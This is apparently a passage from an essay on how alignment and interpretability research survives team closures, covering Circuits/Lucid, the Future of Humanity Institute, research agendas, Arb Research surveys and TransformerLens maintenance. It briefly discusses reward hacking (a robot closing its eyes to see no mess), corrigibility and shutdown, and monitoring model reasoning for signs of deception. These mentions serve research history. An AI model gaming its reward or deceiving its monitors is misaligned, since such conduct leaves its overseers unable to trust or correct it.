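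The agents are unusual successors because they had never worked with anybody and had to rely on code and text. During development, the researchers compared three ways of giving each agent access to the others' findings. Keyword search did poorly, and so did a remote search service, because the agents mostly typed keywords into that too. Copying all the findings into each agent's workspace worked best, since the agents could then come across things they wouldn't have known to look for. The researchers did not test this at full scale, but it suggests that how people arrange a record may matter as well as what they include. The agents' logs also keep every failed attempt, unlike most papers.

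No one has continued OpenAI's work on its own preference data, the part that had gone worst, and no one outside OpenAI can unless it releases the data. Anthropic's production trial is the closest thing to another attempt. It also used a company's private data on which answers people prefer, and it produced no clear gain either. The methods and models were different, so this could be a coincidence. Still, outsiders can repeat only the encouraging results, because both disappointing ones come from private data.

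### Circuits, Lucid and Microscope

The Circuits work began earlier, on networks that recognise images. From 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues on OpenAI's Clarity team published a series of articles called the Circuits thread in the online journal Distill. They tried to identify what single neurons respond to, and then to use the network's weights to work out how those neurons combine. For example, a neuron that detects cars might draw on others that detect wheels and windows. A connected group like this is a circuit. The work was an early form of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal numbers to try to explain how it computes its outputs.

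Olah then left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, where a new series, the Transformer Circuits thread, applied the approach to language models. This fits the people explanation very well, since the same research programme, with much the same name, started up at the company its leader had joined. The programme had also moved once before, from Google. Lucid, the software library behind many of the pictures in the Circuits articles, was released by Google alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018, when Olah worked there.

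Lucid shows what a neuron responds to by making a picture. The program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron more active, until something recognisable appears, such as fur or a curved edge.

The library is no longer in active development. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it as archived, which means that people can read and copy the code on the code-hosting site GitHub but can't change it there. The last update was in February 2023, and 85 reported issues were still open in January 2025. According to the introduction to *Lucid*, the volunteers who maintain it can offer little technical support, and the library does not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the Google software it runs on. Users of Google's online notebooks can add a line that switches back to version 1, but only while Google offers that version.

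Outsiders preserved much of what Lucid could do. *Lucent* adapts it for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow. Its developers say they have no affiliation with Lucid or with OpenAI's Clarity team, and they credit Lucid's authors with the design. In Naur's compiler case, group B needed help from the compiler's authors with a similar adaptation. Lucent's developers seem to have worked mainly from the code, although they may have asked questions that left no record. Lucid is also much smaller than a compiler, and Lucent's developers describe their version as pre-alpha, meaning early and unfinished.

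In 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website it meant to last. The site shows pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight image models, so that a researcher can look up a neuron without running any software. Analytics India Magazine quotes the site's statement that its main value is in providing "persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparison. But the site lasts only as long as OpenAI pays for the server. If the site went down, someone with the models could in principle make the pictures again with Lucent, but they would be slightly different, and any paper that identified a neuron by linking to its Microscope page would have a dead link.

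Nobody seems to have built an equally complete public atlas for the language models that researchers study now, and most of them are far too large to examine neuron by neuron. Lost knowledge doesn't fully explain Lucid's decline. The people who had used it most turned to language models, where its main technique works badly because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. They needed new tools, and Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, built one, the TransformerLens library, after leaving the company.

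### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute had, in principle, the most time to prepare a record, because its university faculty froze hiring in 2020, four years before the institute closed. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Sandberg, a researcher there since 2006, describes the institute's history and main ideas and gives some advice for anyone who wants to start another. He calls the report an epitaph and warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased.

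Sandberg's final report is franker than most. He writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew to around 40 staff. He also explains that the institute gave people contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, which let it take a chance on unusual candidates. A successor would struggle to find these details in the research papers.

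The institute either took less care of its website or was not allowed to maintain it. Sandberg says that in 2022 staff lost the ability to update it. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a simple landing page replaced the site on the day of the closure, with a short statement put up by the philosopher Toby Ord. Many footnotes in the final report cite Internet Archive copies of the old site.

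The way the institute closed left little opportunity for a handover. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, told Ough that the news came in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who said the institute was closing and Hammond would have to return the computer.

By then, much of the institute's work had moved elsewhere with the people who did it. Its AI governance programme, which Allan Dafoe set up in 2017, grew into its largest team and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. When the team left, its members could still talk to everyone they had worked with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the institute, became the founding executive director of a sister centre at Cambridge. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Leike, who is also part of the weak-to-strong generalization case, spent some time at the institute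 before working at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A group blog that the Future of Humanity Institute helped start in 2006 led to LessWrong, a forum where people who never worked at Oxford still discuss many of the same questions. Philosophy is probably easier than engineering to continue from published papers, since a reader can reply to an argument in one of Nick Bostrom's papers without buying lab equipment or training a model. The institute takes some credit for what AI labs now study, but other groups were working on the same topics, and Sandberg concedes that some of them did most of the work of building the new fields.

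#### What the institute could not pass on

Sandberg's personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* describes what was lost when the institute closed. Its longest example is a room with whiteboards around most of its walls, where Sandberg often learned what colleagues were thinking about by walking past. When someone tried out a calculation there, others would come over and criticise it, which sometimes led to a long collaboration. Meetings and emails can do some of this, but they interrupt people. The final report includes a photograph of one of Sandberg's boards from April 2008, which shows part of a calculation about black holes inside planets but doesn't record what anyone said about it.

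The essay also describes the institute as a meeting place where newcomers picked up ideas, problems and "folk knowledge", with longer-serving staff as its local memory. Passing on that knowledge required new people, and the hiring freeze kept most of them from joining. Ough reports that the university relaxed the freeze occasionally, and only after negotiation. The institute had therefore probably stopped passing on much of its knowledge well before it closed.

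Sandberg quotes an unnamed member who doubts that anyone could rebuild the institute from a description. The member thinks it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, so an administrator who copied its structure would reproduce the outward form without whatever made it work. But the member also thinks that some of the culture spread to other communities, and that the institute proved such a place could exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the same point about nuclear weapons.

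This view deserves some doubt, since people who loved working somewhere tend to think it irreplaceable. Several of the ingredients also sound easy to write down. "Buy large whiteboards and put them where people walk past" is a simple written instruction, like "keep the lead short" in the laser case. A new institute could follow it on its first day, but would need longer to find people who stopped to read the boards.

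### The cases that are missing

Something survived in all three histories, so they cannot show on their own what helps research survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 research teams end. Ninety have published good write-ups, and strangers continue the work of ten of those. The other ten teams have published nothing useful, and the work of one continues. Someone who studied only the 11 surviving projects would find that ten had good write-ups and might conclude that write-ups are the key to survival. They would have to count the 89 projects that stopped to see that 11% of the well-documented projects continued, compared with 10% of the others, so the write-ups made almost no difference.

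The Future of Humanity Institute's Covid-19 forecasting project is a partial example, from outside alignment research, of a project that stopped. The institute's researchers set it up early in the pandemic, and it advised officials in several governments and, by Sandberg's count, reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned countries of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. According to Ough, the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because the grant was to pay outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

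The people who understood the project were still there, and its website is in the Internet Archive. Better documentation wouldn't have helped Kulveit hire the engineers. It might have helped another group take over, but forecasts go out of date within weeks, so a successor who found the archived site a year later would have had little reason to restart the project.

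## Research agendas followed over the years

Case histories mostly leave out the projects that failed. Research agendas are more useful here because they list problems before anyone knows which ones will lead to progress. Someone who follows an agenda for ten years can count the problems that nobody took up as well as the ones that flourished.

### What a stranger needs from an agenda

Suppose a team leaves behind only the line "look into length bias in reward models". An engineer in the same field could guess what it means, but wouldn't know where to start or when to stop. An entry that a stranger could act on needs five parts:

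- Problem statement: reward models may score long answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing.
- Why it matters: a language model trained on those scores will learn to ramble.
- First experiment: add empty sentences to 500 answers and see whether the scores rise.
- Sign of success: a correction that stops the rise without making the reward model worse at predicting which answers people prefer.
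- Condition for giving up: the added sentences change the scores by less than the usual variation between two training runs.

A team can do without the last two while it exists, because anyone who is unsure can ask. After the team is gone, a successor has to guess whether a weak result means the idea is bad or they made a mistake.

Four agendas show how often authors supply these parts. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the oldest in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in 2016, with six authors including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were then at Google. The other two cover mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts from December 2022, collects projects for newcomers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*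 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a long review with more than two dozen authors.

| Part | MIRI (2014) | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Nanda (2022) | Sharkey and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | A few mathematical puzzles | Five problems, illustrated with a cleaning robot | 200 short entries, grouped by topic | Long discussions of broad problems |
| Why it matters | An argument about superintelligent AI | Accidents with real machine learning systems | A case for each topic | Links to scientific and engineering goals |
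| First experiment | None, though there are partial results to extend | Suggested for each problem | Often the entry itself, with a difficulty rating | Seldom |
| Sign of success | A theorem or a satisfactory definition | Sometimes | Seldom | Mostly calls for better tests |
| Condition for giving up | None | None | None for individual problems | None |

None of the four agendas includes guidance on when to drop a problem. The omission is understandable, since authors write agendas partly to recruit people, but a successor can't easily work out alone when to stop.

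### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* after ten years

The first of the five problems is avoiding side effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room shouldn't knock over a vase that stands in the way. The authors suggested putting an agent in a toy world with a simple task and breakable obstacles, then checking whether it learned to avoid them without being told. Other researchers did almost exactly that. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalised agents for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, used a different penalty for taking action a in situation s:

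penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i is how well the agent could then expect to do at another goal i, and the sum covers a set of such goals, which can be random. Breaking the vase ruins the agent's prospects at any goal that involves a vase, so the penalty is high even if nobody specified that vases matter.

Researchers have mostly stopped pursuing this line of work as a separate agenda. By 2023, a survey by Gavin, of the consultancy Arb Research, listed Turner under two other agendas, one of them on steering language models through their activations. The toy worlds were of little use to people who studied chatbots, but AI agents that can delete files raise the same problem again.

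Reward hacking fared much better as a research topic. In the 2016 example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. Researchers now also call this specification gaming. Training language models against reward models has made it an everyday engineering problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists relevant work from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later helped measure how far a language model can push up a reward model's score before real quality starts to fall.

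The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. The problem then was that people couldn't check everything an agent did, just as the owner of a cleaning robot can't inspect every room. The suggested first experiment was to give an agent its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts at a simple task and test whether it still learned nearly as fast. Later researchers mostly worried about answers that people couldn't judge however long they looked, which is the problem behind weak-to-strong generalization. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, worked on the new version at OpenAI, and by 2023 Gavin thought the big labs were "betting the farm on scalable oversight". A new researcher who traced the term back to 2016 would find an experiment with little bearing on the current problem.

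Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing disasters, such as a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei, Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam, who later led Mission Alignment, built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing this, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI stopped maintaining it, and a group at Peking University built a replacement, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. No OpenAI researcher seems to have been involved, so this is good evidence for the record explanation. The topic now belongs mainly to academics, who call it safe reinforcement learning. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* mentions a project on it under a programme of the US National Science Foundation.

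The last problem, distributional shift, split into two research topics. A robot that learned to clean offices may be dangerous in a factory because it doesn't notice that the surroundings are unfamiliar, or because it pursues the wrong goal there. Academics studied the first problem as out-of-distribution detection, and alignment researchers studied the second as goal misgeneralisation. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six authors, was still listed in 2023 under an agenda for measuring the first. The 2024 edition no longer has an entry for that agenda, although it cites an academic review of the subject elsewhere.

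None of the five problems has disappeared, but only scalable oversight became a central programme at the frontier labs. Several authors kept working on it when they joined those labs, which fits the explanation that agendas continue through the people who work on them. But scalable oversight also suited language models unusually well, and researchers with no connection to those authors might have chosen it for that reason alone.

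### MIRI's agent foundations agenda

MIRI's researchers wanted to define mathematically what a reliable AI would be. One puzzle was how an agent could trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict. Another was how to reason about a world that contains the reasoner, since standard theory treats an agent as separate from its surroundings. The agenda also covered decision theory, uncertainty about mathematical facts, how an AI could learn people's values, and corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off.

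MIRI's staff made most of the early progress, including a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The public record is thinner after 2018, when MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the agent foundations team as inactive, notes that some members continue elsewhere, and describes MIRI as a governance organisation.

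Several of the puzzles are still in the 2025 edition. It lists the one about trusting a successor as "tiling agents", with between one and ten people working on it, and names only Abram Demski, who used to work at MIRI. This is the clearest example of the people explanation. Corrigibility attracted more outsiders, including the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who tries to design agents with no preference about when they are shut down. Marcus Hutter, whose theory of ideal agents MIRI had criticised, has co-written a paper on how such agents fail when they are part of the world they reason about. Strangers seem able to take up a precisely stated puzzle fairly easily, as they can a philosophical argument, though few have taken up these.

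### Two lists for interpretability

Nanda's list was easier to follow up because readers could record what they did. One reader put the problems into a spreadsheet. A shared online table, titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also has columns for existing work, people currently working on a problem, and people who want collaborators or a mentor.

By 20 July 2023, seven months after publication, the table showed existing work, though not necessarily solutions, on only 12 of the 200 problems. That count comes from a prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), where a handful of people bet on what the share would be at the start of 2025. At one point they estimated 23%, or 46 problems. The figures probably understate how much people used the list, because those who solved a problem didn't have to fill in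 the table, and those who tried for a month and failed had even less reason to.

In mid-2024, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, a non-profit in London, published its own spare project ideas. The team praised Nanda's list, then a little over eighteen months old, for helping people enter the field, but wrote that many of the list's projects no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier.

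The 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is more likely to last, partly because it is less specific. It groups problems by whether they concern improving the methods, applying them to particular goals, or the field's social and technical difficulties. Its authors, who include Nanda, come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, so readers will still have many people to ask if one team closes. Sharkey and colleagues also published it in a journal. But a beginner with a free weekend would get more from the older list.

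### What the yearly surveys counted

Arb Research's yearly surveys are the closest thing to a census of agendas. In the first, Gavin complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". He found that, apart from a few very broad topics, the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

| Edition | Entries, roughly | Links, roughly | Main way of choosing |
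|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 54 | 200 | The author had heard of it, and at least one person was recently working on it |
| 2024 | 60 | 300 | The previous list, plus searches of papers and forum posts |
| 2025 | 70 | 800 | More than 3,000 collected links, filtered by a language model and then by hand |

The number of links is a poor measure of the field's growth. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 links to 360. Most of the increase beyond that must come from a more thorough search.

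Of the 54 entries in 2023, about 40 still had their own entry in 2024, some under new names. Four merged into others. For example, Gavin had hoped that two plans for AI with mathematical safety guarantees would combine, and a year later they shared the heading "Guaranteed safe AI". Two moved to the lists of agendas that were inactive or had no public output. The other eight or so, including imitation learning and the agenda on unfamiliar inputs, disappeared without explanation.

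If about 74% of agendas kept a separate entry each year, around 22% would still have one after five years (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22). This roughly agrees with Gavin's impression of near-total turnover. The estimate is crude, because some entries are whole organisations and older agendas may be more likely to last than new ones. It also can't be extended to 2025, because that year's editors sorted agendas more by type of solution and less by the people behind them, so the entries don't match those from earlier years.

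Superalignment's entry shows how hard it is to say when an agenda has ended. The survey's 2024 edition listed "the name" of the OpenAI team as inactive. A reader asked whether the team itself hadn't gone too. A contributor to the survey replied that the agenda was still being pursued elsewhere in the community, and the reader agreed. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI but kept an entry for weak-to-strong generalization.

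The surveys also have large gaps. They cover only public information, mostly leave out policy, and favour work that someone has already described in writing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* explicitly excludes anything without a manifesto, so a team with plenty of tacit knowledge but no agenda doesn't appear. The editors spent an hour or two on each entry. In 2024 they left out Steve Byrnes's research on social instincts, which had been in the previous edition, until Byrnes pointed out the omission in a comment.

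For the 2025 survey, the editors had ten friends read the draft and asked fifty researchers to check the parts they knew. According to the *Methodology*, they gave language models only one simple task at a time, under close supervision. Even so, a researcher at the company AE Studio found that all three titles listed for its work were invented, although the links led to real papers. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. Errors like these matter more in an archive than in a news post, because someone who searches for an invented title years later will find nothing.

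### Writing down a decision to stop

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool in the field, and announced that it would put less work into them. Most teams behind those vanished agendas did not publish this kind of update.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break a model's activations into meaningful parts. In its basic form, it turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild x from them. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

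‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The first term penalises differences between x̂ and x, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped each feature would then correspond to one idea, such as a request for something dangerous.

The team tested this hope on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared detectors built from a few sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. The autoencoder detectors could match it on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team suspected that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, though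 they did not call them useless.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes the new approach as applying lightweight tools to concrete safety problems and using measurable test tasks to check whether they help.

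Unlike the agendas, these posts name the task, the simpler method that did better, and the size of the gap, so anyone who thinks the team gave up too early knows which result to beat. Many readers kept working on sparse autoencoders anyway. Arb Research lists 44 pieces of work on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes them, for the year to November 2025, though some came out before the March post or were already under way.

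Individual researchers can also publish the problems they see in agendas they have worked on. In 2024, Max Harms proposed a way to make AI systems corrigible, and the next year he criticized it in *Serious Flaws in CAST*. The 2024 survey listed David Matolcsi on the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He wrote *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* in 2025, by which time the survey no longer listed him there. If the team ever closes, that post may be more useful to a newcomer than the team's original plans.

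### Problems their authors have left behind

A written agenda can also do harm. It stays online unchanged after its authors move on, and newcomers, who have the least contact with them, may spend months on problems that no one else still considers promising. Even a recent agenda can be out of date. Nanda and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the January 2025 review, and two months later they helped write the post announcing their team's move away from sparse autoencoders. The review discussed the tool's weaknesses, but readers could not have learned from it that a leading team was about to cut back its work on the method.

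Putting the year on each revision is the obvious remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a list first issued in 2025, and from the year in its title, anyone holding the earlier version can see that a newer one may exist. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote, partly revises *Concrete Problems* under new headings, but a reader of the 2016 paper would have to find it independently.

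Revisions need someone to write them, so they work worst for teams that have broken up. The Superalignment team had a four-year plan, but after the first year no one was left to amend it. A condition for abandoning an agenda avoids this problem, because the authors write it at the start and someone else can apply it later.

Revisers should also be careful about deleting old entries. In 2023 the survey included an Anthropic agenda to make language models reason aloud in plain English, so that people could check the reasoning for signs of deception. The 2024 edition moved it to the agendas without public output. By 2025, models that reason at length before answering had become common, and the survey listed monitoring that reasoning as a separate agenda, with 17 pieces of work. Deleting the entry in 2024 would have hidden an early statement of the idea just before other people needed it.

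## Maintenance records of shared interpretability libraries

Software from 2016 often won't run unless somebody has kept repairing it, whereas a research agenda from that year is still readable. Maintainers of shared libraries mostly work in public, and their release notes, code changes and funding requests show who took over from whom and what the new maintainer could and couldn't work out. TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, has the fullest record of this kind in mechanistic interpretability. It has changed maintainers three times since 2022.

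### Hooks, caches and activation patching

A language model computes its output in a long series of steps, and users normally see only the result. An interpretability library gives researchers access to the intermediate steps. It loads the model and attaches hooks, small functions that run whenever the calculation reaches a named point. A hook can save the activations (the numbers computed at that point) or replace them before the calculation continues. Saved activations go into a cache, where the researcher can look them up by name.

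*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. One of its examples comes from Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, and the experiment looks for the ones that supply the name.

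1. Run the model on the sentence and subtract its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". These raw scores for possible next words are called logits.
2. Run it on a corrupted version of the sentence, for example with other names, and cache the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again, with a hook that replaces one head's output at the last word with the cached output.
4. Work out the percentage change, 100 × (s_patched − s_clean) / s_clean, where s is the difference between the two logits.
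5. Repeat for the other 143 heads.

If the clean score is 3.5, the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John" (e^3.5 ≈ 33). If patching one head lowers the score to 2.1, a 40% drop, that head probably helps produce the right name. If patching a head raises the score, the head was pushing the model toward the wrong name.

Without a library, a successor would first have to find where the model's code computes each attention head's output, which is often mixed in with the other heads' outputs. They would then have to write the hook, store the activations and make sure a hook from one run didn't affect the next. A mistake at any of these stages can produce wrong but plausible numbers. In TransformerLens, one function runs the model and fills the cache, and another runs it with hooks the researcher supplies.

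### How TransformerLens changed hands

The design goes back to an internal tool at Anthropic. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool let researchers attach "probes" to named points inside a model, and includes short code examples for saving an activation and setting a neuron to zero. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used the tool for essentially all of their interpretability work. It was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's other software and would have been little use elsewhere. Anthropic published the description without the tool's code, and the team invited other labs that wanted to build something similar to get in touch.

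Anthropic did release another tool that month, PySvelte, for drawing interactive diagrams. The index of the Transformer Circuits Thread links to PySvelte's code but has only a note about Garcon. Despite the code release, TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* describes PySvelte as unmaintained. Garcon's design lasted better because Neel Nanda rebuilt it.

Nanda co-wrote the Garcon post before leaving Anthropic. In the TransformerLens README, Nanda recalls trying to do independent research and becoming extremely frustrated with the open-source tools. Nanda wrote the library in response, originally calling it EasyTransformer, and credits Garcon as the main inspiration for its core features. This fits the people explanation, because the person who built the open version had worked with the original, even though anyone could read the post.

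A main use of Garcon, which Elhage and colleagues wrote, was studying models too large for a single computer. Nanda designed his library for small models that run in an online notebook. It gave outsiders a similar way of working, but they still had no access to the largest models.

Joseph Bloom maintained the library next, and at the end of March 2024 he asked the software engineer Bryce Meyer to take over. Meyer, who had nearly 15 years of professional experience but no research background, started part-time in early April. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the project dealt with every outstanding code contribution in the first month, merging about 30 from around 20 people. Many had waited a long time for a reply. Meyer also spoke to about a dozen users and split up a file of nearly 3,000 lines that held 18 components in no useful order.

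While updating old demonstrations, Meyer found that releases within version 1 had broken users' code, mostly by renaming things. Meyer didn't know how many such changes there were and decided that looking for them all would be a poor use of time, so some of the history was not recovered. The next release became version 2.0, with a promise that code written for it would work until version 3.0. Many more releases followed, and piwheels' *transformer-lens* lists 25 between June 2024 and June 2025.

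Funding came in small amounts. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months' work on a redesign, plus $3,000 for a mentee. Nanda had suggested the application and paid for the two months, although he had not been involved with the library for a while. Meyer later reported funding for full-time work to the end of the year, apparently 2025.

Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that he had worked with Meyer on several complex projects at his previous job, and that Meyer had introduced him to the library. Larson followed the redesign from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn, and took over when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer remained available for questions while Larson finished the release.

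#### What the personal links show

Bloom recruited Meyer in conversation, and Meyer brought in a former colleague. Such personal links would be common even if newcomers could learn the job from the code alone, because poorly paid jobs are hard to fill and maintainers naturally ask people they know. Maintainers also have to give a successor the power to publish new versions, which run on other people's computers, so they have good reason to choose someone they trust. It may also be true that people can learn the job only from someone who has done it, as Naur's theory suggests.

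The two new maintainers had different amounts of contact with their predecessors. Meyer started within days of being asked and cleared the backlog in a month, which suggests that an experienced engineer could learn enough for routine work from the code, its tests and its users. Larson had the harder job of taking over a half-finished redesign, but had months of overlap with Meyer. Because Meyer was there to help, the successful release doesn't show whether a stranger could have finished the redesign from the documents alone.

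The maintainers have also written down more of what they know. TransformerLens' *Contributing*, its guide for people who want to change the code, includes conventions that grew out of repeated failures. One concerns small differences between the library's numbers and the original model's, which can come from a bug or from harmless rounding. The guide recommends rerunning both calculations at double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits instead of the usual seven or so. If rounding caused the gap, it shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and if it stays the same size there is a bug. This trick takes only two sentences to explain, but people usually don't write such knowledge down, and experienced engineers may use it for years without mentioning it.

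In mid-2026 the project added instruction files for AI agents. *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of TransformerLens' code with its history, includes a set of changes that credits Claude Fable 5 as co-author of support for about a dozen model families. While adding one of them, Claude and its human co-author found that the library read a setting for how a model encodes word positions but never applied it. Fixing this also corrected some of the tests for an older model. As far as the record shows, Claude worked without help from Nanda or Bloom, which is some evidence for the record explanation. But adding a model is the best-documented job in the project, with many earlier examples to copy, and the library had an active maintainer at the time.

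### The redesign of April 2026

Earlier versions of the library contained one general implementation of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Contributors had to fit each new model family into it, so analysis code written for one model worked on all of them. But each addition took a lot of work, and any mistake could make the library's copy of a model compute different numbers from the original. When Meyer took over, missing models were already one of users' most common complaints.

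Version 3.0 keeps each model's original implementation, usually the one published by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them. For each model family, a contributor writes an adapter that maps parts of the original code to a standard set of names, and the library attaches its hooks at those points. At release, Larson counted 48 supported architectures and about 9,000 models, while Meyer had put the figure for version 2 at 200 models. The maintainers replaced the core because the founder's design, even in good condition, couldn't keep up with new models, whereas Naur expected successors to ruin a design until someone had to start again.

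The new loading function, TransformerBridge, replaces HookedTransformer. The table shows what happens to an old notebook.

| In the old notebook | In version 3 | What its owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Loads models with HookedTransformer | Still works | Nothing until the next major version |
| Expects processed weights | TransformerBridge leaves the weights as published | Turn on compatibility mode |
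| Uses a hook name such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | The new name is `blocks.0.hook_in` | Keep the old name as an alias, or change it |
| Uses a short model name such as `gpt2` | Works, with a warning | Switch to the full Hugging Face name |
| Spreads a model over several processors | Missing from TransformerBridge at release | Use a later 3.x release |

The change to the weights is the most dangerous, because it can alter a result without causing an error. HookedTransformer rearranged the weights on loading in ways that left the model's predictions the same but made its internal numbers easier to interpret. One step shifted the logits so that they averaged zero. Suppose a model knows only two words and gives them logits of 12 and 10. Subtracting the average, 11, leaves 1 and −1. The gap is still 2, so the probabilities stay the same. Now suppose that one attention head had added 5 to both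 logits. In the raw numbers, the head seems to raise the first word's chances considerably. After the shift, its contribution is zero, which is more useful because the head had no effect on the choice between the words.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the raw-weight results of such analyses as "wrong". Someone who moves an old notebook to TransformerBridge therefore has to add a line that turns on compatibility mode, which restores the old processing. Larson writes that the old hook names still work through an alias layer, but according to the page on compatibility mode, they work only after the user turns it on. If that page is right, forgetting the line may stop the notebook with an error, which would at least alert its owner.

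Larson expects the aliases to last through all of version 3 and lists them as candidates for removal in version 4. In April 2026 Larson also intended to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, but had not made a final decision. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* now presents the removal as settled. Meanwhile, HookedTransformer is less thoroughly tested than before, because the maintainers switched off its end-to-end tests over a fault in the testing system. The contributing guide warns that changes to HookedTransformer are "essentially untested" end to end.

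A successor who only wants to rerun a notebook from 2023 may be better off installing the version its author used. The README gives a command for installing version 2, and package indexes keep many older releases. This works only if the author recorded the version and the older software it needs is still available. The exact version number is important for anything written under version 1 because of Meyer's undocumented changes.

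### Other libraries and who supports them

NNsight has wrapped original model code from the start, so it can work with almost any open language model, but its users have to deal with Hugging Face's inconsistent names. For example, GPT-2 and Llama keep their layers under different names. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives both models' layers the same names.

Wrapping existing model code also exposes researchers to changes in that code. Dumas describes a Hugging Face update that made the layers of Qwen and Llama models return a plain array of activations instead of a tuple containing the array. Code that took the first item of the tuple now took the first slice of the array, so many experiments went wrong without an error message. Whenever nnterp loads a model, it tests that the arrays have the expected shapes and that changing an activation changes the output,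 and these tests caught the problem on the first day. Such tests record the author's expectations in a form that a successor can run without understanding every line.

Unlike Garcon, Anthropic's circuit-tracing method has an open library. The method breaks a model's activations into features and maps how they lead to a particular output. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as members of its fellowship programme, with two Anthropic researchers as mentors. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues repeated an Anthropic finding on Google's small open model Gemma 2. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it had features for "Texas" partway through its computation. When the team suppressed those features and strengthened the "California" ones, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44%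 to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely completion at 30%.

Since the mentors had helped create the method, this is good evidence for the contact explanation but little evidence of what strangers could have done. EleutherAI released its own implementation at about the same time. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations to replicate and extend the work, so knowledge of the method no longer depends on one employer.

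SAELens holds code for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Meyer moved a related tool there from TransformerLens just before version 2.0. Neuronpedia is a website for looking up features and sharing circuits without writing code, a bit like OpenAI's Microscope. It also depends on someone paying for its servers, but Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* shows new tools arriving in 2026 and a page for exporting data. A link to a saved circuit contains the features the user selected and the labels they chose, so if the site closed, someone with the underlying files could use the link to recover much of the circuit.

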